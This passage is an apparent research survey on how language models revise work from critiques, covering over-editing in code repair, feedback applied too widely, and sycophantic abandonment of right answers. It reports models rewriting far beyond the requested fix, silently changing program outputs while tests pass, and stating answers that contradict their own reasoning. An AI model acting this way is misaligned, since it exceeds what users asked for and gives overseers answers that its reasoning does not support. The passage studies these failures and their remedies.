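Some decline is inevitable, because a program passes only when every bug is fixed. If a reviser fixes each bug with probability $p$, independently of the others, it fixes all $n$ of them with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.9$, that probability is 90% for one bug, 73% for three and 59% for five. The programs with more bugs may also have been harder to repair for other reasons. To show that extra points in a critique interfere with each other, researchers would have to keep the program the same and test whether the reviser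 fixes a given bug less often when the critique also mentions others.

Chen and colleagues suggest splitting a critique into steps and having the model apply one at a time. They cite a 2022 study by Nijkamp and colleagues, which found that the CodeGen models often followed instructions better when the instructions came over several turns. This evidence comes from small, old models, and stronger ones may not need the instructions split up.

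Working in steps also has a drawback, because each new revision can undo an earlier one. Suppose that taking five points separately raises the chance of applying each one from 90% to 95%, but each later revision has a 2% chance of undoing any given earlier fix. The first fix has to survive four more revisions, the second three, and so on, which gives ten chances for a fix to be undone. The chance of ending with all five fixes is then $0.95^5 \times 0.98^{10}$, or 63%, compared with 59% when they are applied together. If the chance of undoing a fix is 3%, the result is 57%, and the advantage disappears. The risk is realistic, since people in the user study by Choi and colleagues complained that the model undid edits they had already accepted.

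A model also has to consider some points together. In the meeting plan, making Ronald's meeting longer could push Nancy's even further outside her free hours. A model that receives the two comments separately might have to redo the first repair when it makes the second. Taking points one at a time makes the most sense when they concern separate parts of the draft.

### Misreading, lack of skill and attachment to the draft

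A model may fail to act on a critique for at least three reasons. It may have misinterpreted the critique. It may have interpreted the critique correctly but been unable to make the change. Or its first answer may have influenced it to write the same thing again, which Verma calls anchoring. Each cause should produce a different result when researchers change the prompt.

| Cause | What should help | What should make little difference |
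|---|---|---|
| Misreading the critique | Making the same point in plainer words | Hiding the draft |
| Lacking the skill | Supplying the finished correction | Plainer words with no new information |
| Attachment to the draft | Hiding the draft, or ruling out its answer | A fuller explanation of the error |

A model may fail to apply a critique because it misreads it. Jiang and colleagues asked models whether they understood each critique and whether they would update their beliefs. The models said yes to the first question more than 95% of the time and to the second more than 96% of the time. This is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that almost always says yes will do so whether or not it goes on to apply the critique. A model's explanations are better evidence. Llama 4 Scout described the perpendicular bisectors correctly before failing to use them, so misreading is an unlikely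 cause in that case. Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice results suggest that misreading is more common in code review, where comments are often indirect.

**Lack of skill.** Jiang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 answer each question 100 times without critiques and grouped the questions by how often it was right. Their figures for MMLU Pro imply that about 103 of 1,189 questions remained unsolved after all the critiques. About 78 of these were among the 257 questions the model had answered correctly less than 10% of the time, and none were among the 570 it had answered correctly at least 90% of the time. Critiques therefore failed mostly on questions the model could rarely answer alone, as one would expect if it lacked the knowledge. But some of these failures could be attachment, because a model that gives the same wrong answer almost every time would also fall in the lowest group.

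Models sometimes fail to fix an error even when the critique contains the correction, so a lack of skill can't fully explain these failures. Qwen3-8B failed in this way on about a fifth of the errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) separates attachment from misreading in six small models that use software tools. Seeing a record of a failed tool call and its error message made every model more likely to write that same call, by an average of 17.38 nats, or a factor of about 35 million. The factor is so large because the exact call was extremely unlikely beforehand. The models went from never writing the failed call to writing it word for word in 19% of cases.

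The researchers then replaced the error message with a neutral one and left the call in the record. Most of the effect remained, so it came from the text of the call, not from a misunderstanding of the error. They note that the models can sometimes read error messages, but the earlier text influences them much more.

The evidence that stronger models stay too close to their earlier answers is mixed. Jiang and colleagues improved results by discarding failed answers, which suggests that the models could find some right answers once they couldn't repeat wrong ones. However, Yen and colleagues replaced the earlier attempts in the prompt with a summary, which should help if the draft's exact wording holds a model back. Success changed by less than two points in coding and instruction following, but fell by 6.1 points on specialist-knowledge tasks and by 14.4 points on a set of medical questions.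 This is not a clean test, because a summary may keep the mistaken idea while losing details that the model needs. Still, the results suggest that current models gain more from seeing their earlier work than they lose by copying it.

GPT-5.2's answers about painting are hard to attribute to a lack of skill, since the model can decline a question. It may have misread the feedback, which on that benchmark gave a verdict on each requirement but no advice on what to write instead. Gemini 3 Flash did not add the refusal until its third attempt at the same task.

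## Revisions that change more than the critique asked

Some revisions fail because they change too much. The model may over-edit, rewriting parts of the draft that were fine. Researchers have studied this mostly in code. The model may also apply a critique to later tasks where it isn't relevant. For example, a complaint about one email may change how the model writes all later emails.

### Sixty lines to fix one

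The 400 Python programs in *When Models Edit Too Much* averaged about ten lines. Of these, 232 contained one planted bug and 168 contained two. The bugs were small, such as `<` in place of `<=` or an index off by one. The smallest repair was to reverse the planted changes, which required changing a single token in half the programs and at most two lines in any program.

One program had an off-by-one error in a single line, which GPT-5.4 fixed by deleting five lines and inserting 60. The new code validated the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. The one-line repair passed the same five tests without any of this. The researchers also gave the program to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, each model's median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the size of the repair depended more on the model than on the bug.

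To measure over-editing, the researchers calculated the excess edit distance

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C),$$

where $C$ is the broken program, $G$ is the smallest repair and $M$ is the model's repair. The distance $d$ between two programs is the number of tokens that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer program. It ignores comments and formatting. If the model's repair is as small as the smallest one, $E$ is 0.

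Suppose a broken program has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong, so that $d(G, C)$ is 0.01. If a model corrects that token and adds 25 new ones, it makes 26 changes and produces a program of 125 tokens. Then $d(M, C)$ is 26/125, or 0.208, and $E$ is about 0.20. The researchers found a similar average, 0.195, for repairs that passed the tests across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

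A repair can have a large $E$ without containing unnecessary changes, since a bug can have more than one reasonable fix. An annotator checked 100 passing repairs with a high $E$ and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. In a separate test, three experienced programmers compared pairs of repairs without knowing which model wrote them. When most of them agreed on which repair was more faithful to the original program, that repair had the lower $E$ 96.9% of the time.

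GPT-5.5 classified the unnecessary changes in 530 passing repairs with an $E$ of at least 0.5. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task again instead of patching the program. These changes mostly take up a reviewer's time, but the 35% of repairs that altered the program's outputs or side effects are more worrying. For example, while repairing a program that recorded CPU use, GPT-5.5 also changed the output from one record per line to a single JSON array. The tests still passed, but any other program that read the records line by line would probably have stopped working.

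### Asking the model to leave the rest alone

The request in these experiments ended with "Fix and complete my function." In a second condition, the researchers added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". With this addition, the average $E$ fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and $E$ fell in all 50 settings. Pass@1, here the share of programs that the model fixed in one attempt, rose by 2.3 points. The table shows some of the models, all with reasoning turned on.

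| Model | $E$, plain request | $E$, asked to preserve | Fixed, plain request | Fixed, asked to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.060 | 0.033 | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.075 | 0.059 | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.145 | 0.077 | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.265 | 0.218 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.395 | 0.226 | 72.3% | 81.0% |
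| GPT-5 | 0.438 | 0.228 | 71.3% | 78.5% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 over-edited the most and fixed the fewest programs. They gained seven to nine points when asked to preserve the code. Some of their extra changes probably introduced new errors.

The plain request may exaggerate how much models over-edit by default, because asking a model to "complete" a function suggests that the function is unfinished and encourages additions. Both versions of the request contained "complete", so the word cannot explain the difference between them.

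Neither reasoning nor model size consistently helped. GPT-5.5 had almost the same $E$ with reasoning as without it, and Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse with it. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, larger models generally fixed more programs, but $E$ rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

Training helped more. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B to reproduce the smallest repairs. The model then fixed 93.2% of programs with the kinds of bug it had trained on, but only 45.8% of those with new kinds. They then tried reinforcement learning, in which a model is scored on its own attempts. A repair that passed the tests scored $0.1 - E$ and one that failed scored −0.2, so a working repair with an $E$ above 0.3 scored lower than a broken one. The model trained this way fixed 78.2% of programs with new kinds of bug, with an average $E$ of 0.050, and its general coding ability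 did not decline.

### When the model has a critique

In all of these experiments, the models received no critique and had to find the bug themselves. A critique that identifies the faulty line might reduce over-editing by giving the model less reason to change the rest of the program. There is a little evidence for this. When the researchers told Qwen3-14B to locate the bug before fixing it, $E$ fell from 0.123 to 0.050. But a limit of three changed lines reduced $E$ further, to 0.024, without any help in finding the bug. The instruction to locate the bug may therefore have helped partly by implying that the repair should be small.

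*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) tests something closer to revising from a critique, because in one condition the models could see the tests and the error messages from their failed attempts. The benchmark plants bugs in working programs and measures precision, roughly the share of the lines a model changed that needed changing. Over several attempts, the models fixed more of the bugs, but their precision stayed the same or fell. Even Claude Code, the most precise system in this condition, reached only about 50%. An error message is evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which lines are fine. A written critique could point those out, though critics rarely mention the parts of a draft that should stay.

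Those models already had instructions to make minimal edits. Without the instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision dropped by 40 points, which supports the finding that asking a model to preserve the code makes a large difference.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* has a harder set of programs that includes bugs spanning several lines. On this set, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a precision of 77.8%, and GPT-5.5 had 60.9%. Yet GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 84.3% of the programs and Opus 4.7 on 75.8%, so a model that over-edits is not always worse at fixing bugs. Extra changes can still break a program. In a sample of failed repairs that contained some correct edits, 39.2% fixed every planted bug but introduced a new error.

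### Summaries and other documents

A similar problem appears in summaries. Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the human instructions from DeFacto, their dataset of corrected news summaries, and compared it with the editor they had trained. GPT-3.5 was about as good at making the summaries factual, with a DAE score of 0.910 against 0.904. But its ROUGE-1 score against the human edits was 72.2, below both the trained editor's 88.7 and the 76.0 that the unedited draft would have scored. The human edits keep most of the draft, so the lower score suggests that GPT-3.5 kept less of it than the trained editor did.

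Without the instructions, GPT-3.5 scored only 36.8 against the human edits. The articles' reference summaries, which other people had written independently, score about 40, so GPT-3.5 seems to have written new summaries instead of editing the existing ones. With the instructions, its output was much closer to an edit, though it still changed other things.

The comparison somewhat favours the trained editor, because only it had seen how lightly these annotators edited. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, but the tendency appears in other models and in tasks other than summarisation. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes language models that make a text more fluent when the task is only to correct its errors. The standard tests for that task penalise a wrong change more heavily than a missed error.

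Unwanted changes can accumulate over many revisions. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them by date. If it makes no mistakes, the result is the original ledger. The researchers applied ten such pairs in a row to documents from 52 fields.

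Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 19 models. After the first pair, their documents scored 96.8 and 94.2 out of 100 for similarity to the originals. After all ten pairs, the scores were 80.9 and 73.1. Results depended heavily on the type of document, and 17 of the models preserved Python files almost perfectly.

The instructions were not critiques, and reorganising a whole ledger gives a model many more chances to make a mistake than correcting one entry. Ten rounds of ordinary comments should therefore do less damage. But the risk is similar in kind whenever a model rewrites an entire document to change a small part of it. Tools that let a model edit files directly could avoid this in principle, but the four models that Laban and colleagues tested with basic tools scored about six points lower on average than they did without them.

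### Carrying a critique into the wrong task

People often want a critique to affect more than one draft. Someone who tells a model not to use emojis in emails to their boss does not want to repeat this for every email. But they may still want emojis in messages to friends, which the critique does not mention.

Models can misjudge how far a preference extends. In an example from *PersEvalBench* (2026), a user planning to go to a concert says they only see original artists, never tribute acts. Later the user wants a restaurant for their parents' anniversary. The faulty reply recommends "the original Osteria Barolo" and compares the choice to the user's rule about concerts.

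Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, call this overgeneralization and describe a training method, C3PO, that is meant to prevent it. The method starts from one sentence of feedback. In one example, the feedback is that the model should answer specific Python coding questions with code alone and no explanation. C3PO then collects three kinds of prompt:

- **In scope.** GPT-4 writes prompts to which the feedback applies, such as a request for a basic queue class in Python.
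- **Near scope.** GPT-4 also writes prompts that resemble those but should get the usual kind of answer, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
- **Out of scope.** Unrelated prompts, such as when the Haitian revolution began, come from an existing collection.

The model answers all of them as it normally would. For the in-scope prompts, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback.

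The training objective has one part that applies the feedback and another that keeps other behaviour the same:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in scope}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{out of scope}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near scope}).$$

Training adjusts the model to make $L$ as small as possible. The first term uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for teaching a model to prefer one answer to another. For a prompt $x$ with original answer $y^-$ and revised answer $y^+$, it is

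$$-\log \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

averaged over the in-scope prompts. Here $\pi_0$ gives the probability of an answer before training, $\pi_\theta$ gives its probability in the model during training, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The term shrinks as the revised answer becomes more likely relative to the original one.

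The other two terms are averages of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the model's original answer to a near-scope or out-of-scope prompt $x$. They grow if that answer becomes less likely. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly training penalises this.

Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on Mistral-7B with 100 pieces of feedback, half of which GPT-4 wrote. They trained the model on each piece separately and compared the new answers with the original model's. In the table, a score of 1 in the middle column would mean the answers followed the feedback much better than before. The last column measures how much the answers to near-scope and out-of-scope prompts changed, so lower is better.

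| Method | Follows the feedback where it applies | Changes answers where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Training on revised answers and unchanged ones | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on in-scope prompts only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

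Putting the feedback in the prompt worked best where the feedback applied, but it also changed many answers that should have stayed the same, even though the prompt told the model to use the feedback only where relevant. C3PO reduced those unwanted changes by 70%. It scored a sixth lower than prompting at following the feedback, though the paper describes it as doing about as well. Someone who cares more about having the feedback followed than about avoiding unwanted changes might still prefer prompting.

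DPO alone did worst in both columns, so the terms that protect other behaviour seem to have helped the model learn the feedback, as well as limiting where the model applied it.

Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023, and a current model may be much better at following instructions in its prompt only when they apply. GPT-4 also wrote many of the prompts and scored most of the answers, so the results partly depend on how GPT-4 classified the situations where each piece of feedback applies.

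### Corrections kept in memory

Some newer systems store what users tell them and add the relevant parts to later prompts instead of retraining the model. This stored information can also affect responses where it doesn't apply. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OP-Bench* with facts and preferences from long conversations. Some of their questions were unrelated to the stored information and others resembled it only superficially, much like C3PO's out-of-scope and near-scope prompts.

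With no memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping personal details out of its answers to unrelated questions. With Mem0, a widely used memory system, it scored 48.2. The score fell similarly on the superficially related questions, from 99.6 to 46.2, so a misleading resemblance was evidently not needed to cause the problem. The problem arose partly because memory systems often retrieved information even when nothing they had stored was relevant. Filtering or compressing the retrieved information helped somewhat, but often made the models worse at using it when they should.

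Corrections can raise a system's average score while seriously harming its answers in one area. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turns experts' corrections into reusable rules. The researchers simulated corrections to 299 questions about clinical trials and tested the system on 1,201 others. Its F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missing values, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. But for 17 questions about anti-VEGF agents, drugs that block the growth of blood vessels, the system reused a rule from a neighbouring group of questions, and the score fell from 100% to 5.9%. Those questions made up 1.4% of the test, so they barely affected the average.

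One remedy is to record where each correction applies. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that stores corrections as rules with a scope, conditions and exceptions. If a user says to add no dependencies "for this refactor only", the system should store nothing, but if the user says "in this project", it should store a rule for that project alone. In a test with 192 instructions, the system stored 113 of the 120 that were meant to last, none of the 48 that concerned a single task, and none of the 24 that didn't make clear when they applied.

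An agent can store a rule correctly and still not follow it. In one set of later tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol violated at least one of the user's preferences in 39.2% of rounds; the rate was 81.5% with the best competing memory system. This measure counts only failures to follow preferences that applied, so it would miss most cases where the agent applied a rule too widely. The test with 192 instructions is better evidence on scope, although Zhou and colleagues wrote those instructions to a fixed set of patterns and real users' instructions are less regular.

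## Wrong critiques and answers that were right

Most of the experiments so far used correct critiques, so a good reviser only had to apply them. But critics make mistakes, and a reviser that obeys every critique will make some correct answers wrong. Resisting every critique would protect those answers, but the reviser would also ignore good advice.

A simple model shows what obedience costs. Suppose that a share $a_0$ of the drafts are right, and that the critic judges any draft correctly with probability $r$. It approves the right drafts that it judges correctly and supplies the right answer for the wrong drafts that it catches. If the reviser always does what the critic wants, accuracy after revision is

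$$a_1 = a_0 r + (1-a_0) r = r.$$

A reviser that follows every critique is exactly as accurate as its critic, regardless of how accurate the drafts are. If 80% of the drafts are right, a critic that is right 90% of the time raises accuracy to 90%, and one that is right 70% of the time lowers it to 70%. A reviser that accepted only the correct critiques would reach 98% with the better critic and 94% with the worse one.

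Faithful use of critiques includes rejecting false ones, so the share of critiques a model follows is a poor measure of it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a different one from another model. About half of the original answers were right, and whenever the original was wrong, the challenge was right. When the challenge was a flat statement such as "The answer should be C", the models adopted it 84.5% of the time. When the models instead judged the two answers side by side, they chose the challenger's only 43.6% of the time. But the side-by-side comparison improves accuracy more. If exactly half of the original answers are right, it raises accuracy from 50% to 62.3%, while the flat statement raises it to 58.6%.

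### Pushback without a reason

Most researchers who study capitulation call it sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The simplest test is to tell a model that it is wrong without explaining why.

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the researchers replied "You are wrong" nine times in a row to models' answers to mathematical word problems. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 31.5% to 19.1% at its lowest point, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 41.0% to 29.1%. Asking "Are you sure?" instead lowered each model's accuracy by about five points. When the researchers only repeated the question to Gemini, its accuracy varied by no more than 2.8 points, so the pushback caused most of the decline.

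The critic in this test keeps objecting even after the model changes its answer. Each problem has five options. If a model responded to every objection by picking one of the other four at random, its break rate would be 1 and its fix rate 1/4, so its accuracy would settle at 0.25/1.25, or 20%, the same as guessing. GPT-4.1-nano's lowest score is close to 20%, though this could be a coincidence.

Pushback affected the stronger models of the time to different degrees. In a version of the test that also reworded the question each time, Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 80.4% to 50.0%, while GPT-4o, on a different set of questions, fell only from 89.5% to 84.1%. On a very hard exam where GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10%, pushback raised its accuracy by roughly two points. Even haphazard switching can raise accuracy when a model has so few right answers to lose.

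Reasoning models are usually better at keeping right answers when challenged. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked nine of them 700 four-option questions and challenged each right answer eight times. The challenges included "Are you sure?", insults, claims of expertise and suggestions of a particular wrong answer. Their consistency score counts an early failure for more than all later ones together. On this score, every model except Claude 4.5 did significantly better than GPT-4o, although the differences were small to moderate.

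The published counts also give the share of right answers that each model abandoned at least once during the eight challenges.

| Model | Right at first, of 700 | Abandoned at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 5.7% |
| Grok-3 | 597 | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 13.2% |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 40.4% |
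| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 52.3% |

Claude 4.5 started with the most right answers and abandoned the largest share of them, so knowing the answer and holding on to it are different abilities. Many of the lapses were temporary. The most common pattern was to give a wrong answer for at least two rounds and then return to the right one. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was generally the most effective challenge, and claiming to be an expert was the least effective. GPT-4o is older than the models it was compared with and differs from them in many ways, so the comparison does not show that reasoning training made the other models steadier.

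A capitulation rate also depends on how the user objects. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven newer models on 240 moral questions and subtracted the rate at which each model changed its verdict without pushback. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often, but a mild objection with no opposing opinion added only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. These questions have no agreed right answers, so the figures measure how easily models change their verdicts, not how often they make mistakes.

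The effect of a challenge also depends on how long the model's reply can be. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged Qwen3-4B on 1,000 exam questions with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When replies were limited to 96 tokens, the model fixed 12.3% of its wrong answers and spoiled 8.4% of its right ones, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. With 1,024 tokens, it fixed 43.2% of its wrong answers and spoiled 13.6% of its right ones, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A test that cuts replies short can therefore make pushback look harmful when it would have helped with a longer limit.

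### Critiques that give a false reason

The critique "You are wrong" gives the reviser nothing to check except the original answer. A bad critique from a colleague usually includes an argument, and the reviser has to find the flaw in it.

Kim and Khashabi varied how much of the argument the model saw. The arguments came from other models that had reached a different answer, so the false ones were not written to mislead. The table shows averages over the eight models.

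| Challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The other answer alone, formally worded | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| The other answer and part of its reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| The other answer and all of its reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Both answers side by side, with the model as judge | 31.1% | 55.7% |

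Adding the full reasoning nearly tripled the share of right answers models abandoned and doubled the share of wrong answers they corrected. At these rates, challenging every answer in this way raises accuracy only if fewer than about 60% of the answers were initially right.

A separate model scored the quality of both arguments in 319 cases. On average, the challenges that succeeded scored slightly higher than the original reasoning and those that failed scored lower, so length alone does not explain which challenges succeeded.

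Surprisingly, the flat statement worked better than a full argument. Casual wording may be part of the reason, as Kim and Khashabi conclude, but the two styles differed in more than tone, because the formal challenges also included instructions to consider the earlier analysis and to reply with only a letter.

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, varied only whether a different answer came with an argument. Qwen3.5-27B answered questions that it got right some of the time, then saw a note saying that another participant had chosen a different option. The note either gave no reasons or included a paragraph of false ones, which Claude Opus 5.5 had been told to make as persuasive as possible. Ni ran the test both with and without Qwen's own worked answer in the prompt.

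| Note | Right answers abandoned, own answer shown | Right answers abandoned, own answer hidden | Wrong answers corrected, own answer shown | Wrong answers corrected, own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 1.9% | 27.6% | 23.3% | 80.2% |
| Claim with reasons | 20.5% | 40.2% | 71.4% | 95.0% |

When the model could see its own answer, as in ordinary revision, it almost never gave up a right answer because of a claim with no argument. It did so about a fifth of the time when the claim came with a false argument. Correct arguments changed its answer in 71.4% of cases, so it seems to have distinguished them from false ones to some extent. A few of the "false" arguments may have been sound, because a second model disagreed with 11.2% of the answer keys it checked.

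Without its earlier answer in view, the model accepted far more corrections but also abandoned far more right answers. Seeing the earlier answer helped the model keep right answers about equally well when Ni presented it as another participant's work, so the model was not just defending its own opinion. As in the experiments on anchoring, having an answer in the prompt made the model more likely to repeat it.

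### Making models harder to sway

People usually notice a model's capitulation before its stubbornness, so the obvious remedy is to make models resist. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of this remedy in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, the user supplied a reference note with evidence for the right answer.

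Llama 3.2 3B abandoned 73.6% of its right answers on average, and corrected 64.1% of its wrong ones when given the evidence. Qwen3-8B, the steadiest of the four models, abandoned 17.1% and corrected 53.7%. All four corrected fewer answers when the same evidence appeared as the user's own opinion. A model can therefore yield too easily to a user's unsupported objection and still give too little weight to a good argument from the same user.

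The researchers then used preference training (DPO) to teach the models to keep right answers under pressure. In the two Llama models and Gemma 3 4B, capitulation fell on all four sets of questions. But in 9 of those 12 cases, the model also became worse at using evidence, by at least one of the two measures. On a fact-checking task, Llama 3.1 8B's capitulation rate fell by 32.9 points, and its use of evidence fell by about 50 points. Qwen3-8B had seldom capitulated before the training, which increased its capitulation on all four sets. Training the models both to resist pressure and to use evidence helped, but in 7 of 16 combinations of model and task, the two skills still did not both improve.

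*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a similar link across a wider range of models. Models that adopted more of a user's false claims also adopted more of the true ones, and simple remedies, such as a system prompt against sycophancy, tended to move both rates in the same direction.

Lee changed Qwen3-4B's internal activations to make it keep its answers. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy stayed the same. The model had to answer immediately in this test, and capitulation and correction seem to be less closely tied when a model has more room to reason. Lee also trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. With short replies, this classifier also helped predict which right answers the model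 would abandon, but with long replies it did not.

### Right reasoning and a wrong answer

A reasoning model can consider an objection, correctly reject it, and then give the wrong answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) describe an example in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*. They asked Qwen3-32B where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, and it chose the right option, C. The user then asked, "Are you sure?" The model went through the options again in its reasoning and concluded that C was correct, but answered D in its reply.

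The researchers call this unfaithful capitulation. To measure it, they challenged the model's right answers up to eight times, as in their other study, and looked at the first time each answer became wrong. Qwen3-32B itself then read only the reasoning and reported which answer it reached. The reasoning still reached the right answer in 50.7% of these first failures on the general-knowledge questions, 50.0% on a harder set of exam questions, and 32% on school mathematics, where the answer is usually the last step of the calculation.

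With Qwen's separate reasoning mode turned off, the share fell to 12.8% on the general-knowledge questions and 14.6% on the exam questions. The researchers conclude that the reasoning mode causes the gap. But the number of failures also changed greatly. On the general-knowledge questions, the model first gave way on 67 questions with the mode on and 179 with it off. The reasoning was correct in about 34 of these failures with the mode on and 23 with it off, and wrong or unclear in about 33 with it on and 156 with it off. So the reasoning mode mainly prevented failures in which the reasoning itself went wrong. It did much less to help the model get from correct reasoning to a correct answer, and may have made that step slightly worse.

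A model given a wrong critique of a right answer can accept the false objection, or reject it and change its answer anyway. Counting changed answers doesn't distinguish these failures, which probably need different remedies. In the first case the model has to get better at judging objections, and in the second it has to follow its own conclusion. The hidden self-correction that Phan and colleagues found is the reverse of the second case, with wrong reasoning followed by a right answer. In both, the written reasoning doesn't reliably predict the model's final answer.

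Although Qwen3-32B was judging its own reasoning, its labels seem sound. GPT-4o checked 100 of the cases, agreed with the label in 86, and found the reasoning inconclusive in 13. The frequency of the problem in other models is less certain. The rate was high for GPT-OSS-20B, which also reasons separately from its answer, and low for Gemma 4 31B with its reasoning mode off, but each rate is based on between 9 and 21 failures.

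When the model's reasoning and answer disagreed, the researchers had it write a new answer to match the reasoning, but this made things worse. On the general-knowledge questions, it corrected 13% of the answers it was applied to and changed 56% from right to wrong. The reasoning often discussed the user's wrong option as well as the right one, and the model sometimes chose the wrong one when it rewrote the answer.

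### ReCrit

*ReCrit* tries to teach a model when to change its answer. During training, the model answers a science question, receives a critique, and answers again. The critique comes at random from templates that challenge, question or support the answer but contain no knowledge of the task. Because the critique's stance is unrelated to whether the answer is right, the model cannot learn that criticism means it should switch. It has to recheck its own work without being given an argument to evaluate.

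The method uses reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each of the four transitions between right and wrong answers. The table compares this method with one that rewards only the final answer.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the final answer alone | ReCrit's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −0.1 |

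A final-answer reward gives the model a reason to keep right answers, but it doesn't distinguish abandoning a right answer from never having found it. Training compares each attempt's score with the average for several attempts at the same question. Suppose there are four attempts, one for each row. With the final-answer reward, both failures score 0.5 below the average. With ReCrit's reward, the abandoned right answer scores 1.125 below and the persistent error 0.225 below, so training discourages capitulation much more strongly. A correction also scores higher than an answer that was right all along, at 0.875 above the average compared with 0.475.

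The small penalty for staying wrong encourages the model to try again. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased the share of questions corrected from 3.48% to 5.09%. At 0.4, corrections fell and capitulations rose, presumably because the model had learned to switch without good reason.

The researchers tested the method on multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and earth science. Average accuracy after the critique rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 45.40% to 55.59% for Qwen3.5-9B. Accuracy before the critique barely changed, so the gain came from what the models did afterwards.

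For the larger model, they added the parts of the method one at a time. The middle columns give shares of all questions.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy after critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.78% | 2.68% | 45.40% |
| Reward for the final answer alone | 3.89% | 3.72% | 45.03% |
| Reward for each transition | 7.54% | 3.33% | 50.12% |
| With the calibrated weights | 7.27% | 2.17% | 51.24% |
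| With more weight on the second answer | 8.11% | 1.68% | 53.00% |
| With the finalization module | 13.54% | 4.58% | 55.59% |

The final-answer reward increased corrections and capitulations by almost the same amount, so the model changed its answers more often but its overall accuracy hardly changed. With the transition reward, the model in the fifth row made almost three times as many corrections as the untrained model, and fewer capitulations.

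The results in the last row are harder to credit to the reward because they also depend on the finalization module, a separately trained model of the same size that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and gives the final option. The module is meant to put the answer into a consistent form, but it added more than five points of corrections and almost tripled the capitulations, so it evidently also changes which answer is given. Without it, the 9-billion-parameter model gains 7.6 points instead of 10.2.

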